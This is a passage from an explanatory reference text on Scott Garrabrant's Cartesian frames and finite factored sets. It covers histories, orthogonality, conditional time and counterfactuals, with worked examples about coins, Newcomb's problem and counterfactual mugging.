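| Both if full, one box if empty | Empty, one box | Full, both boxes |
| Both, full or empty | Empty, both boxes | Full, both boxes |

The agent no longer controls the contents, since no row has a full box in both columns. This result is rather coarse, because the definition treats a predictor that errs once in a million forecasts the same as one that errs half the time. The agent still can't observe the contents, because both columns are mixed. If we externalize the contents, the agent can observe them, and its only remaining choice is again how to respond to an empty box. The table now includes the world in which the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, but only in a column where its response to a full box is already part of the environment.

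A two-boxer would draw a different frame, with the same four policies as rows but "full" and "empty" as columns, and with every combination possible. Here the agent can observe the contents, controls how many boxes it takes, and can take both on seeing the million. The definitions apply to both frames and give no reason to prefer either. They do make the disagreement precise, since the frames differ over whether the contents can stay fixed while the policy changes.

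The preference for updateless time doesn't determine which frame to use either. Suppose the agent sees a full box and eliminates every world in which the box is empty. In the one-column frame, the only world left is "full, one box", so the agent still can't take both boxes. It would think it could only if it were already using the two-boxer's frame.

### What the modeller has to supply

Garrabrant wanted to derive time, but his definition lets the modeler choose the partitions. Any partition counts as a time, whether or not anything happens in that order.

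For instance, the definition still gives a frame if we externalize Yosef's third digit before his first. In one column of this frame, the environment has set Yosef's third digit to 0 and Zoe copies his first digit. Yosef's choice of the first digit then determines the second, so he can't observe the second digit in this frame, although he can in the frame we get by externalizing his first digit. This difference is evidence about the true order, and we can find it from the table alone. But the definition has no rule for using such evidence to reject a sequence of times.

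Garrabrant said that this treatment of time was only his favourite so far, and he suggested an alternative for future work that would rely less on the modeller. It would list every pair of partitions where some part of the agent can choose the first while observing the second. For example, Yosef can choose both of his digits while observing nothing, or choose only the third while observing the first two, so he can observe less when he chooses more. Garrabrant thought that the boundary of what is possible, where refining one partition means coarsening the other, "looks a lot like time".

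The table's entries must also be supplied, which requires knowing what would happen under each policy, including those the agent will never adopt. For a deterministic agent, this brings back the problem of counterpossibles, because all but one of the rows describe its decision function returning something it doesn't return. Shah notes that a frame takes choice as fundamental and so doesn't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. A frame describes agency from the chooser's point of view.

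Uncertainty about mathematics is even harder to represent in a frame. A frame starts with a set of possible worlds, many of which never happen. An agent that hasn't worked out a digit of π can imagine ten answers, but only one is possible. Similarly, an agent that hasn't finished simulating its predictor doesn't know the entries in its own table. Garrabrant worried that frames were too updateless to handle such cases and called the extension to logical uncertainty a major open problem. He hoped frames would clarify which parts of a proof about oneself are true inputs, but that depends on solving this problem. Until someone does, frames can represent a version of the dependence order but not the derivation order.

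In 2021, Garrabrant concluded that Cartesian frames "mostly" fail to capture a meaningful notion of time, and that his next formalism, finite factored sets, succeeds. A frame assumes that the agent's option and the environment's option can vary independently, and that each pair of options leads to one world. Garrabrant said on the AXRP podcast that year that, by the time he finished the work on frames, he thought both assumptions should follow from something more basic. He had a similar complaint about logical induction, which he said builds on time even though he didn't yet know what time was.

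His diagnosis fits the Newcomb example. The one-boxer and the two-boxer disagree about what can vary independently, so a formalism that takes the answer as given can't help them resolve it.

Much of the structure of frames carries over to factored sets, which represent possible worlds as combinations of independent basic variables called factors. Garrabrant says that a factored-set model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it doesn't specify which factor is the agent and which is the environment. Externalizing part of an agent corresponds to a model with three factors. In Yosef's case, these are his first digit, his rule for picking the third digit, and Zoe's policy. The first two together represent Yosef at the start, and the rule alone represents him after he picks the first digit.

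## History and time in finite factored sets

The factors in a factored set are basic variables that can vary independently, and their values together pick out each possible world. Garrabrant defines everything else, including "before", in terms of which factors a variable depends on.

Suppose someone tosses a penny and a dime. There are four possible worlds:

- World 0: both coins land heads.
- World 1: the penny lands heads and the dime tails.
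- World 2: the penny lands tails and the dime heads.
- World 3: both coins land tails.

Three partitions divide these worlds into pairs. Penny, {{0, 1}, {2, 3}}, is the question of how the penny landed. Dime, {{0, 2}, {1, 3}}, is the same question about the dime. Match, {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}, is the question of whether the coins landed the same way. Match is also called the exclusive-or of the other two.

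### Splitting the worlds into factors

A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each always leaves exactly one world. Penny and Dime form a factorization. For example, choosing "penny heads" and "dime tails" leaves only world 1. In the discussion accompanying the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, John Wentworth described a factored set as a set with a coordinate system attached.

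Penny alone is not a factorization, because "penny heads" is true in two worlds. Penny, Dime and Match together are not a factorization either, because there is no world where "penny heads", "dime heads" and "the coins differ" are all true.

The number of worlds must equal the product of the numbers of parts in the factors. Four worlds therefore require either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each, and each part must contain two worlds in the second case. Only Penny, Dime and Match divide the worlds that way, and any two of them work together. So there are exactly four factorizations:

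- the complete result, {{0}, {1}, {2}, {3}}, as a single factor
- Penny and Dime
- Penny and Match
- Dime and Match

The number of factorizations grows quickly for larger sets, unless the number of worlds is prime. Garrabrant counts 1,681 factorizations for a set of eight worlds.

### Finding a variable's history

Let the factors be Penny and Dime. The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine the value of X. The history of Penny is {Penny}, and the history of Dime is {Dime}. The history of Match is {Penny, Dime}, because you need to know both coins to tell whether they match.

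"Smallest" here means that the history is contained in every set of factors that fixes X. Such a set exists because, as Garrabrant shows, if two sets of factors both fix X, then the factors they share also fix X. Without this result, two sets with nothing in common might each be enough, and there would be no smallest one.

Given any two worlds s and t that agree on the factors C and D share, the proof builds a third world r, which Garrabrant calls a chimera, by copying the factors in C from s and the rest from t. Since r agrees with s on C, X has the same value in r and s. r also agrees with t on D, because every factor in D is either copied from t or shared with C, where s and t agree. So X has the same value in r and t, and therefore in s and t, which means the shared factors are enough to fix X. Repeating this for every set that fixes X leaves a smallest one.

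The argument works only if the world r exists, which the definition of a factorization guarantees. If we had treated Penny, Dime and Match as three basic variables, {Dime} would fix Dime, and so would {Penny, Match}. These sets share no variables, so Dime would have no history.

The set of factors must also be finite. On AXRP, Garrabrant gave the example of an endless sequence of bits and the question of whether it contains finitely many ones. We can answer this while ignoring any finite number of bits, so no bit belongs to every set of bits that is enough to answer the question, but the empty set isn't enough.

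In a finite factored set, a factor belongs to the history h(X) if changing that factor alone would change X in at least one world. Otherwise, we could leave it out. This test is close to Halpern's definition of dependence, with the factors as the variables that we change.

### Orthogonality and time

Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. X is before Y if h(X) ⊆ h(Y), meaning that every factor in X's history is also in Y's. X is strictly before Y if Y's history also contains at least one other factor.

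| Variable | History | Orthogonal to | Strictly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penny | {Penny} | Dime | Match |
| Dime | {Dime} | Penny | Match |
| Match | {Penny, Dime} | Neither coin | Neither coin |

Both coins are strictly before Match, and neither coin is before the other. Two variables can also be unordered without being orthogonal. If we add a quarter, "the penny and dime match" and "the dime and quarter match" both depend on the dime, but each also depends on a coin that the other doesn't.

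Penny, Dime and Match are three of the fifteen partitions of the four worlds. The partition with a single part, which makes no distinctions, has an empty history, so it is before every variable and orthogonal to all of them, including itself. The histories of Penny and Dime contain one factor each. The histories of the other twelve, including Match, the number of heads and the complete result, contain both factors, so the order doesn't distinguish between them.

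The talk *Finite Factored Sets* has a larger example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. Garrabrant takes the starting states of the cells as factors. A cell's state after one step has nine factors in its history, and its state after two steps has twenty-five. One state is strictly before another if it occurs earlier by the clock and is close enough to influence the other in the time between them, so the factored-set order never contradicts the clock in this example.

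### Coarse variables and ties

If X is coarser than Y, then X is never after Y, because any factors that fix Y also fix X, so h(X) ⊆ h(Y). Garrabrant needed a result like this for his proposal to untangle loops by putting an abstract version of an event before the detailed version. The puzzle about copies in causal graphs doesn't arise here, because two copies of a variable are the same partition and so have the same history.

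However, a coarser variable isn't always strictly before a finer one. Penny is coarser than the complete result and strictly before it. The number of heads is also coarser than the complete result, but both have the history {Penny, Dime}, so each is before the other, but not strictly. A coarser variable is strictly earlier only if its history leaves out at least one factor in the finer variable's history.

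An earlier partition isn't necessarily coarser than a later one. Penny is before Match, but someone who knows only that the coins match can't work out how the penny landed.

Two variables can tie in this order even when neither is coarser than the other. For example, "Did both coins land heads?" and Match have the same history, although neither answer always determines the other. In clock time, two variables tie only when they take their values at the same moment.

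Garrabrant also shows how to define the order without mentioning histories. X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If h(X) is contained in h(Y), a variable that shares no factor with Y can't share one with X. If h(X) isn't contained in h(Y), some factor is in X's history but not in Y's, so it is orthogonal to Y but not to X. For example, Match isn't before Penny, because Dime is orthogonal to Penny but not to Match.

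On AXRP, Garrabrant explained that two variables are orthogonal when tweaking one has no effect on the other. On that reading, X is before Y if anything we can tweak without affecting Y can also be tweaked without affecting X. Orthogonality is symmetric, but it is enough to define this directed order.

### Conditioning on a fact

Learning a fact can connect variables that were orthogonal. If we learn that the coins match, the penny's result reveals the dime's. Only worlds 0 and 3 remain, and within them either {Penny} or {Dime} alone fixes Penny. These sets have no factor in common, so there is no smallest set that fixes Penny. The earlier proof fails because combining the penny from world 0 with the dime from world 3 gives world 1, which we have ruled out.

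Garrabrant deals with this by adding a second condition. Suppose we know that the world belongs to some set E. The history of X given E is the smallest set of factors H for which two things are true:

1. Within E, the factors in H fix X.
2. If we take the factors in H from one world in E and all other factors from another, the result is always in E.

Given that the coins match, {Penny} and {Dime} both fail the second condition, so the history of each coin is {Penny, Dime}. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value share no factor. Penny and Dime are orthogonal, but not given Match.

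The counterpart in causal graphs is d-separation. In the graph Penny → Match ← Dime, both arrows point into Match. By the rule in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026), such a node blocks the path unless we condition on it or one of its descendants. So the coins are also separate in the graph until we learn whether they match.

The two approaches differ when some variables are functions of others. Recall the pair of coin results, their mean, and a noisy reading of the mean, whose independences no causal graph fits exactly. A factored set with three factors, the two coins and the noise, does fit them:

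- Given the mean, the reading depends only on the noise and the pair depends on at most the two coins, so the reading and the pair are orthogonal.
- Given the pair, the mean is constant and has an empty history, so the reading and the mean are orthogonal.
- With nothing given, the reading's history contains all three factors, so it isn't orthogonal to the pair and the mean together.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the difference to intersection, a rule that d-separation always obeys. Under this rule, if Z is separated from X given Y, and from Y given X, then Z is separated from X and Y together. The coins and their mean are a counterexample, which conditional orthogonality can represent because it doesn't obey the rule.

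### The fundamental theorem

Nothing so far has involved probabilities. A probability distribution respects the factors if it makes them independent, so that the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. For example, if the penny lands heads with probability p and the dime with probability q, world 1 has probability p(1 − q).

Garrabrant's fundamental theorem says that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every distribution that respects the factors. Independence given Z means that, for all values x, y and z,

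P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z).

The word "every" is essential. Penny and Dime are independent whatever p and q are. For Penny and Match, we can compare the probability that the penny lands heads and the coins match with the product of the two separate probabilities:

pq − p[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

If the dime is fair, the difference is zero, so Penny and Match are independent even though they aren't orthogonal. If the dime lands heads 51% of the time, the chance of a match is 51% when the penny lands heads and 49% when it lands tails, so they are no longer independent. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar example to distinguish independence from orthogonality, but they mistakenly bias the penny rather than the dime. Penny and Match then remain independent, because with a fair dime the chance of a match is 1/2 however the penny lands.

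Another example is a message combined with a random string of bits by exclusive-or. The result provides no information about the message to someone who doesn't have the random string. But it isn't orthogonal to the message, since changing the message would change the result.

The formula for Penny and Match also suggests why the theorem holds. Two variables are independent exactly when certain polynomials in the factors' probabilities equal zero. A polynomial that is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere. So if two variables aren't orthogonal, they can be independent only at exceptional values, such as q = 1/2, and arbitrarily small changes to the probabilities can make them dependent.

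### From causal graphs to factors

Garrabrant modelled his definitions on Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs, and each has a counterpart there.

| Causal graphs | Factored sets |
|---|---|
| A given list of variables | All partitions of a set of worlds |
| The graph | The factorization |
| A path of arrows from X to Y | X is before Y |
| X and Y have no common ancestor | X and Y are orthogonal |
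| X and Y are d-separated given Z | X and Y are orthogonal given Z |
| D-separation matches independence in every distribution that fits the graph | The fundamental theorem |

For the fourth row, a node counts as one of its own ancestors.

Garrabrant and colleagues convert a graph into a finite factored set by creating a separate factor for each node and each combination of values its parents could have. Each factor specifies what value the node would take if its parents had those values. The factors usually don't correspond to the nodes themselves, because factors have to be independent and a node normally depends on its parents.

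In the earlier example, Yosef picks a binary digit and then Zoe picks one, so the graph has an arrow from Yosef's digit to Zoe's. The conversion gives three factors: Yosef's digit, Zoe's response to a 0, and Zoe's response to a 1. Each has two values, so there are eight worlds. The history of Yosef's digit contains only that digit. Zoe's digit has all three factors in its history, since each affects her digit in some world. Yosef's digit is therefore strictly before Zoe's.

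Zoe's two responses together make up the policy she had in the Cartesian frame. Each world includes both, although she uses only one, so a factored set built this way is updateless in the same sense as Garrabrant's frames.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conversion preserves the graph's structure. One node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before the other in the factored set, and d-separation between nodes matches conditional orthogonality. Converting a factored set to a graph isn't always possible, as the example of the coins and their mean shows.

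The factored-set order doesn't distinguish between X affecting Y directly and X affecting Y through something else. It has a counterpart for the ancestors in a causal graph but not for the parents. Garrabrant thinks this could be an advantage for modelling continuous time, in which there is always another moment between any two. But such models would require extending the theory to infinite sets, where even the definition of history can fail.

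### Is this order a kind of time?

The definitions don't involve a clock or an unfolding process. In the talk, Garrabrant said he would use "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably, though he thought there might be more to say about this philosophically.

Garrabrant and colleagues justify the word "before" by supposing that someone reveals the factors one at a time, in any order. If X is before Y, they say, X is always known by the time Y is. This is true of Penny and Match, because nobody can tell whether the coins match until they have seen both.

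But the question "Did both coins land heads?" has the history {Penny, Dime}, so Penny is strictly before it. If someone reveals the dime first and it shows tails, the answer is already no, even though the penny is still hidden. Discussing a similar case on AXRP, Garrabrant said that stopping early doesn't count, because one has to specify in advance all the bits one will use. With this restriction, the claim is correct. "X is before Y" then means that every factor needed to find X is also needed to find Y, which is weaker than saying that X is always settled by the time Y is.

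The order also depends entirely on the choice of factors. For the same four worlds, each factorization gives a different result.

| Factors | h(Penny) | h(Dime) | h(Match) | Strictly after the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete result | {Complete result} | {Complete result} | {Complete result} | None |
| Penny and Dime | {Penny} | {Dime} | {Penny, Dime} | Match |
| Penny and Match | {Penny} | {Penny, Match} | {Match} | Dime |
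| Dime and Match | {Dime, Match} | {Dime} | {Match} | Penny |

The choice of Penny and Match would suit a different procedure, in which someone tosses the penny, draws a card marked "same" or "different", and places the dime accordingly. We can't tell from the set of worlds which procedure took place, so that information has to come from the modeller or from data. Garrabrant notes that we can read the order as running from more basic concepts to those derived from them, in which case it need not be temporal.

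In a comment on the post series *Finite Factored Sets*, Chris van Merwijk showed how far the order can depart from clock time. Suppose the laws of physics are reversible, so that the state of the world at noon determines what happens before and after. If we take the state at noon as our factors, events become "later" as we move away from noon in either direction. At any given place, the state two seconds before noon comes after the states one second before and one second after noon. Van Merwijk thought the order captured the symmetry of the laws naturally, but wasn't sure what to make of comparisons across noon. The order agrees with the clock in the Game of Life only because Garrabrant chose the starting states as factors.

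It seems best to treat factored-set time as an exact version of the dependence order, relative to a choice of factors. It can't represent the derivation order, because a variable's history doesn't show how much work it takes to compute the variable from its factors. A digit of π, for example, is the same in every possible world, so it has an empty history and comes before everything else, however long it takes to compute. Giving it a non-empty history would require including impossible worlds in which the digit is different.

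Finite factored sets have no clock, which is an advantage for someone who wants a decision to precede a forecast of it. Van Merwijk gives the example of a computer that calculates a function of its input, and considers only worlds in which it does so correctly. The output is then coarser than the input or equal to it, so it is never after the input. If the input is the results of both coins and the output is the penny's result alone, the output is strictly before the input, even though the computer produces it later. Van Merwijk thought this property was probably desirable, but expected it to disappear if worlds in which the computer doesn't perform the calculation were also included. For instance, if the computer might malfunction independently of the coins, the output's history includes a factor that the input's doesn't, and neither comes before the other.

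## Placing a decision and its prediction in a factored set

Someone can intend to take one box and absent-mindedly take both, and a predictor can misread a person it has examined. If these errors have separate causes, the cause of the slip affects the act but may not affect the prediction, while the cause of the misreading affects the prediction but not the act. If we treat each cause as a factor and know precisely how the predictor works, we can work out whether the decision comes before the prediction.

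### Three predictors

The following model is this reference's own illustration, not one of Garrabrant's. It has three factors with two values each, and therefore eight worlds:

- D is the agent's disposition, which is to take only the big box with probability 0.7 and to take both with probability 0.3.
- N is whether the agent slips and does the opposite of what they were disposed to do. This happens with probability 0.1.
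- M is whether the predictor makes an error, which happens with probability 0.05.

The act is A = D xor N (exclusive-or), so it matches the disposition D unless the agent slips. The act's history, the smallest set of factors that determines it, is {D, N}.

The act and the prediction aren't factors themselves, because a good prediction isn't independent of the act.

The predictor could work in any of three ways:

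- A noisy scan of the agent's brain reads the disposition but sometimes gets it wrong, so P = D xor M.
- A perfect scan always reads the disposition correctly, so P = D.
- A simulation follows the agent all the way to the act, including any slip, but sometimes reports the wrong result, so P = A xor M.

| Predictor | Accuracy | History of the prediction | Disposition or prediction first? | Act or prediction first? |
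|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy scan | 86% | {D, M} | Disposition | Neither |
| Perfect scan | 90% | {D} | Neither, as they are the same variable | Prediction |
| Simulation | 95% | {D, N, M} | Disposition | Act |

"First" here means strictly before. The noisy scan matches the act if neither mishap occurs or if both do, since a slip and an error cancel out. This has probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

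The order of a decision and its prediction depends on what the prediction tracks and on whether "decision" means the agent's disposition or its act. The disposition never comes after the prediction, but the act can come before it, come after it, or do neither.

Accuracy doesn't determine the order. If the agent slipped only 1% of the time, the perfect scan would be right 99% of the time and the simulation still only 95%, but every history would stay the same.

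Putting the act strictly before the prediction requires a very capable predictor, because the prediction has to depend on everything the act depends on, including the slip. Neal stipulates that the predictor isn't omniscient and can't see the future directly, so the simulation would have to detect the causes of the slip before it filled the boxes. This might be feasible if the agent slips because of a bad night's sleep. But if a chance event in the deliberation room causes the slip, an ordinary predictor can't track it, so the act can't come before the prediction.

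Neal mentions that Schmidt argued in 1998 for viewing a highly accurate predictor as a case of backward causation, even though Schmidt's scenario has none in the ordinary sense. Similarly, the factored set for the simulation puts the act before the forecast, but nothing has to travel back in time, because the disposition and the causes of the slip can both be examined before the forecast is due.

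Suppose the agent never slips and the predictor never errs. N and M then have only one value each, so they are no longer factors. The disposition, the act and the prediction become a single partition with the history {D}, and none comes strictly before another. The act and the prediction also coincide if the agent can slip but the simulation never errs. The agent's choice of boxes and the predicted choice can be strictly ordered only if the predictor is sometimes wrong.

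The eight worlds have other factorizations, but the model's probabilities rule out at least one of them. With the noisy scan, we could use the act, the prediction and the error as factors, because together they determine the disposition and the slip. The act and the prediction would then be orthogonal, much as they are in the two-boxer's Cartesian frame, so any probability distribution that respected those factors would make the two independent. They are not independent in this model, because the big box is full 91% of the time when the agent takes only that box and 24% of the time when the agent takes both.

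### What if the agent had taken both boxes?

Suppose the agent is disposed to take only the big box, doesn't slip, and takes it. How much would they have got by taking both?

Garrabrant suggests answering such questions with chimeras, the mixed worlds he used to prove that histories exist. We start with the actual world and replace some of its factors with those of another world. This gives a single answer when we change the disposition, which is a factor, but not when we change the act, because we can do that by changing either the disposition or the slip. The payoffs below are averaged over the predictor's errors.

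| | Noisy scan | Perfect scan | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes only the big box, as disposed | $950,000 | $1,000,000 | $950,000 |
| The agent slips and takes both | $951,000 | $1,001,000 | $51,000 |
| The agent is disposed to take both and does | $51,000 | $1,000 | $51,000 |

With either scan, whether the agent gains or loses money by taking both boxes depends on why they do it. They gain $1,000 if they take both by a slip, because the scan doesn't detect it, but lose far more if they do so because their disposition is different. This is close to the disagreement between two-boxers and one-boxers, who can accept the same factors and still differ over which one to change.

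With the simulation, the reason makes no difference, and taking both boxes costs $899,000 on average. A two-boxer could still hold the forecast fixed, but in this model that requires changing M along with the act, which means supposing that the predictor would also have been wrong.

Garrabrant calls a partition "counterfactable" if knowing its value is enough to work out every factor in its history. The disposition is counterfactable, but the act isn't, because someone who sees the agent take both boxes can't tell whether the agent slipped.

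Few partitions meet this standard, so Garrabrant also defines a weaker version relative to W, a partition representing what the agent cares about. X is counterfactable relative to W if, given X, the factors in X's history taken together are orthogonal to W. If we care only about W, it then doesn't matter which of those factors we change to get a different value of X.

Let W be the payoff. With the simulation, once we know the act, the payoff depends only on M, so the act is counterfactable relative to the payoff. With either scan, the payoff still depends on the disposition even when we know the act, so the act isn't counterfactable relative to the payoff.

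Garrabrant thinks this explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others seem ill-defined. In the ill-defined ones, the supposition isn't specific enough to determine all its effects. "The agent takes both boxes" is an example when the predictor works by scanning the agent. The definition identifies the missing detail but doesn't determine how to fill it in. A one-boxer will want to add that the agent had a different disposition, and a two-boxer will want to add that the agent departed from its old disposition at the last minute.

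### A model of the effects, then the effects

In the same paper, Garrabrant returns to the loop in which an agent acts because of effects that come later. His remedy is still to put a model of the effects first, then the decision, then the effects. In a factored set, the model can be a partition coarser than the state of the world after the decision. Garrabrant says only that factored sets "possibly" provide the tools to resolve such loops, and he doesn't work through an example.

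The person who drives to the shop to eat dinner can serve as an example. Suppose there are three factors: whether the shop is open, whether something distracts the person from going, and whether they oversalt the food. The person phones the shop and learns whether it is open. They drive there if it is open and nothing distracts them.

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| The person's model, "driving there would get me dinner" | {shop} |
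| Whether they drive | {shop, distraction} |
| A full record of the evening | {shop, distraction, salt} |

Each of these is strictly before the next. The model is also coarser than the record, as long as the record includes whether the shop was open. So the order Garrabrant wants is possible.

But the model comes before the decision in this example only because it is conditional. It describes what driving would lead to, not whether dinner will happen. Suppose the person's model were instead "I will eat dinner tonight". They eat dinner exactly when the shop is open and nothing distracts them, which is also exactly when they drive. Dinner and the drive are then the same partition, so neither can come strictly before the other.

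A model can also contain too much. Suppose the person learns on the phone that pears are on offer, and this makes no difference to whether they drive. The offer is then in the history of the model but not in the history of the decision, so the model is no longer before the decision, even though everything in it is true. A model is before the decision only if each factor behind the model affects the decision in at least one world.

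Garrabrant's proposal seems least suited to models that are mistaken, because a mistaken model isn't a coarser version of what happens. Suppose the shop has a recorded message that is sometimes out of date, and add this as a factor. The histories become:

- Model: {shop, message}
- Whether they drive: {shop, message, distraction}
- Record of the evening: {shop, message, distraction, salt}

The order stays the same, but for a different reason. The record of the shop, the drive and the meal doesn't always determine what the person believed. If the shop was open and they stayed at home, they might have been distracted or misinformed. So the model isn't coarser than the record, and it comes first only because it influences the decision, which influences the evening.

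An accurate model comes before the full effects even if it doesn't influence them, but a model that is sometimes wrong comes before them only if it does. For example, if a neighbour always knows whether the shop is open in the evening, their model is coarser than the record and therefore before it, even if the neighbour never speaks to anyone. If the neighbour sometimes gets it wrong, for reasons that affect nobody else, their model isn't before the record.

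On AXRP, Garrabrant said that if the coarse model is only a noisy approximation of what happens, there won't really be an arrow from one to the other. That seems right for the neighbour. For the person who drives to the shop, a chain of ordinary influence replaces the arrow, and as with the trader, there is no loop to remove.

The same approach can place the events in Newcomb's problem. Garrabrant proposed that an abstract version of the action comes first, followed by the filling of the boxes and then the full action. In the simulation case, the abstract version can be which boxes the agent takes. The order then holds strictly if the full action also includes the agent's reaction on opening the big box and some detail that the forecast doesn't depend on, such as which hand the agent used. In the noisy scan case, neither the act nor the forecast comes before the other, so the abstract version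 has to be the agent's disposition. In the perfect scan case, even the disposition doesn't come strictly before the filling of the boxes, because the two always match.

### Observing a fact

If the boxes are transparent, the agent sees the result of the forecast before acting. Whether the agent can treat that result as given is a question about observation, which Garrabrant defines in terms of orthogonality. The definition uses three things: a partition that represents the agent's possible choices, a fact E that holds in some worlds, and the partition W of what the agent cares about. The agent observes E if two conditions hold:

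1. The choice is orthogonal to whether E holds.
2. Given that E doesn't hold, the choice is orthogonal to W.

In other words, the choice can't affect whether E is true, and if E is false, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. Garrabrant stresses that observing E in this sense means that the agent can safely assume E when choosing, not that E is true. If E is false, the agent loses nothing by having assumed it.

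For example, suppose the factors are the weather, whether the agent takes an umbrella if it rains, and whether they take one if it's sunny. The agent cares about the weather and about whether they have an umbrella. The choice made by the part of the agent that responds to rain doesn't affect the weather, and it makes no difference on a sunny day. That part therefore observes that it's raining, and can choose as if rain were certain.

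The whole agent doesn't observe rain by this definition, because their policy includes a response to sun, which matters when it doesn't rain. Garrabrant adds a second definition for this case, in which an agent observes a partition instead of a single fact. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to the partition and must divide into parts, one for each possibility in the partition, such that each part makes a difference only if its possibility is true. The whole agent observes the weather in this sense, since their policy divides into a response to rain and a response to sun.

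An agent that chose once, without knowing the weather, would fail this test because its choice would be a single, indivisible factor that matters in both rain and sun. Cartesian frames gave the same result for the umbrella table without conditional rows.

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the factors can be the agent's response to a full box, its response to an empty box, and whether the predictor errs. The history of the contents includes the response to a full box, so that response isn't orthogonal to whether the box is full. The first condition therefore fails, and Garrabrant concludes that the agent doesn't observe the contents.

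The second condition holds for the response to a full box. If the box is empty, the agent never uses that response, and it doesn't affect what they take or how much they get. So the only obstacle is that the agent's choice affects what they see.

The response to an empty box meets both conditions, because it doesn't affect the contents and makes no difference when the box is full. The part of the agent that chooses this response can therefore assume that the box is empty and take whatever is there. This agrees with the Cartesian frame for the same problem, where externalizing the contents left the agent only the choice of how to respond to an empty box.

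Orthogonality doesn't come in degrees, so the response to a full box fails the first condition even if the predictor is barely better than chance. Someone facing such a weak predictor would lose very little by treating the contents as fixed. The definition therefore covers only cases where that assumption is completely safe, and excludes cases like this one where it is good enough.

### Counterfactual mugging

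An agent can also fail to observe something its choice doesn't affect. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns this only after the coin has landed tails. Should the agent pay?

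The bet on a digit of π is a version of this problem that uses the digit in place of a coin. Thinking longer before a coin toss would not have revealed the outcome.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, as in that bet, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100. Nesov rules out the easy ways of reconciling these two facts. The agent couldn't have made a binding promise beforehand, because they didn't know about the game. The deal will never recur, so a reputation for paying wouldn't help. Nesov also asks readers to suppose that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of many-worlds quantum mechanics, so that the agent can't take comfort in having richer copies elsewhere.

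A factored set for this problem needs only two factors, the coin and the agent's response to the request. If Omega's prediction is always correct, the worlds have these payoffs:

| | Agent would pay on tails | Agent would refuse on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | −$100 | $0 |

The response is orthogonal to the coin, so the agent meets the first condition for observing tails. They don't meet the second. In the worlds where the coin lands heads, the response determines whether the agent gets $10,000 or nothing, so it isn't orthogonal to what they care about. Garrabrant therefore concludes that the agent can't be said to observe the result of the toss.

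People who would refuse to pay can accept all of this. One of them replied to Nesov that the coin has already landed and that handing over $100 now won't increase the chance of getting $10,000. People who refuse know the coin landed tails, so they don't need a guarantee that assuming tails would be harmless if it had landed heads. Garrabrant's second condition matters only to someone who still gives weight to the heads worlds when choosing, that is, an updateless agent.

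The choice of W leads to the same disagreement. If the agent cares only about money they get when the coin lands tails, then W doesn't include the payoffs on heads, and the response is orthogonal to W given heads. That agent refuses to pay after observing tails. So the definition doesn't show that anyone should pay, only that refusing requires disregarding the payoffs on heads.

Another objection in the comments is that there could just as easily be a being, which the commenter called No-mega, who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is the better policy if p is below about 33%.

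Other commenters answered that the problem stipulates Omega, who is standing in front of the agent, and that nobody has any evidence of No-mega. This is a good reply for someone who conditions on having met Omega. It is less convincing for someone who evaluates policies from before the meeting, because they have to decide which facts about the encounter to take as given. Either way, No-mega only gives the agent's response to Omega's request another way to matter in worlds where Omega never makes the request, and doesn't help the agent observe tails.

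Garrabrant suggests that orthogonality can be something an agent assumes to make decisions, as well as a property of the world. An agent that sees a coin land heads might assume that its choice has no effect in the worlds where the coin landed tails. This might be only approximately true, but embedded agents have to work with approximations. For most coins, the assumption saves a lot of thought and loses the agent almost nothing, but the corresponding assumption about Omega's coin would cost the agent $4,950 on average, measured before the toss.

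### Time under a condition

The act and the prediction are unordered in the noisy scan, but they become ordered if we assume that one of the two mishaps doesn't happen. Garrabrant defines conditional time using the history of a variable given a fact, as he did for conditional orthogonality. X is before Y given E if the history of X given E is contained in the history of Y given E.

In this model, the order of the prediction and the act depends on which of two reasonable idealizations we make. If we condition on the scan making no error, the prediction depends only on the disposition, while the act still depends on both the disposition and the slip, so the prediction is strictly before the act. If we condition instead on the agent not slipping, the act depends only on the disposition, while the prediction depends on both the disposition and the error, so the act is strictly before the prediction.

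Garrabrant thinks conditional time could be useful in cases like this, where time appears to run in different directions under different assumptions or at different levels of description. He suggests it might help flatten some causal loops. On AXRP, he also suggested it might help define agents. Agents might be things whose internal order of time, in which dinner comes before the drive to the shop, for example, tends to disagree with the order in physics. He called this "a vague hope" and hasn't given such a definition.

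Garrabrant also writes in his paper that it isn't clear whether conditional time has any important philosophical meaning, though he finds it plausible that it does. The penny and the dime give a reason for this caution. Whether they match is normally strictly after both coins. But given that they do match, the answer is the same in every remaining world, so its history is empty and it comes strictly before both coins. The coins are tossed just as before, and the order reverses only because we stopped considering the worlds in which they differ.

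## Learning the order from probabilities

The order in a factored set depends on the factors, which so far have always been given. We could order the act and the prediction for each of the three predictors only because we knew how each one worked. An agent facing an unfamiliar predictor might have only records of what earlier agents did and what the predictor forecast. Garrabrant's 2021 paper shows that it is sometimes possible to infer the order from such records, which he calls temporal inference.

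### From independence to order

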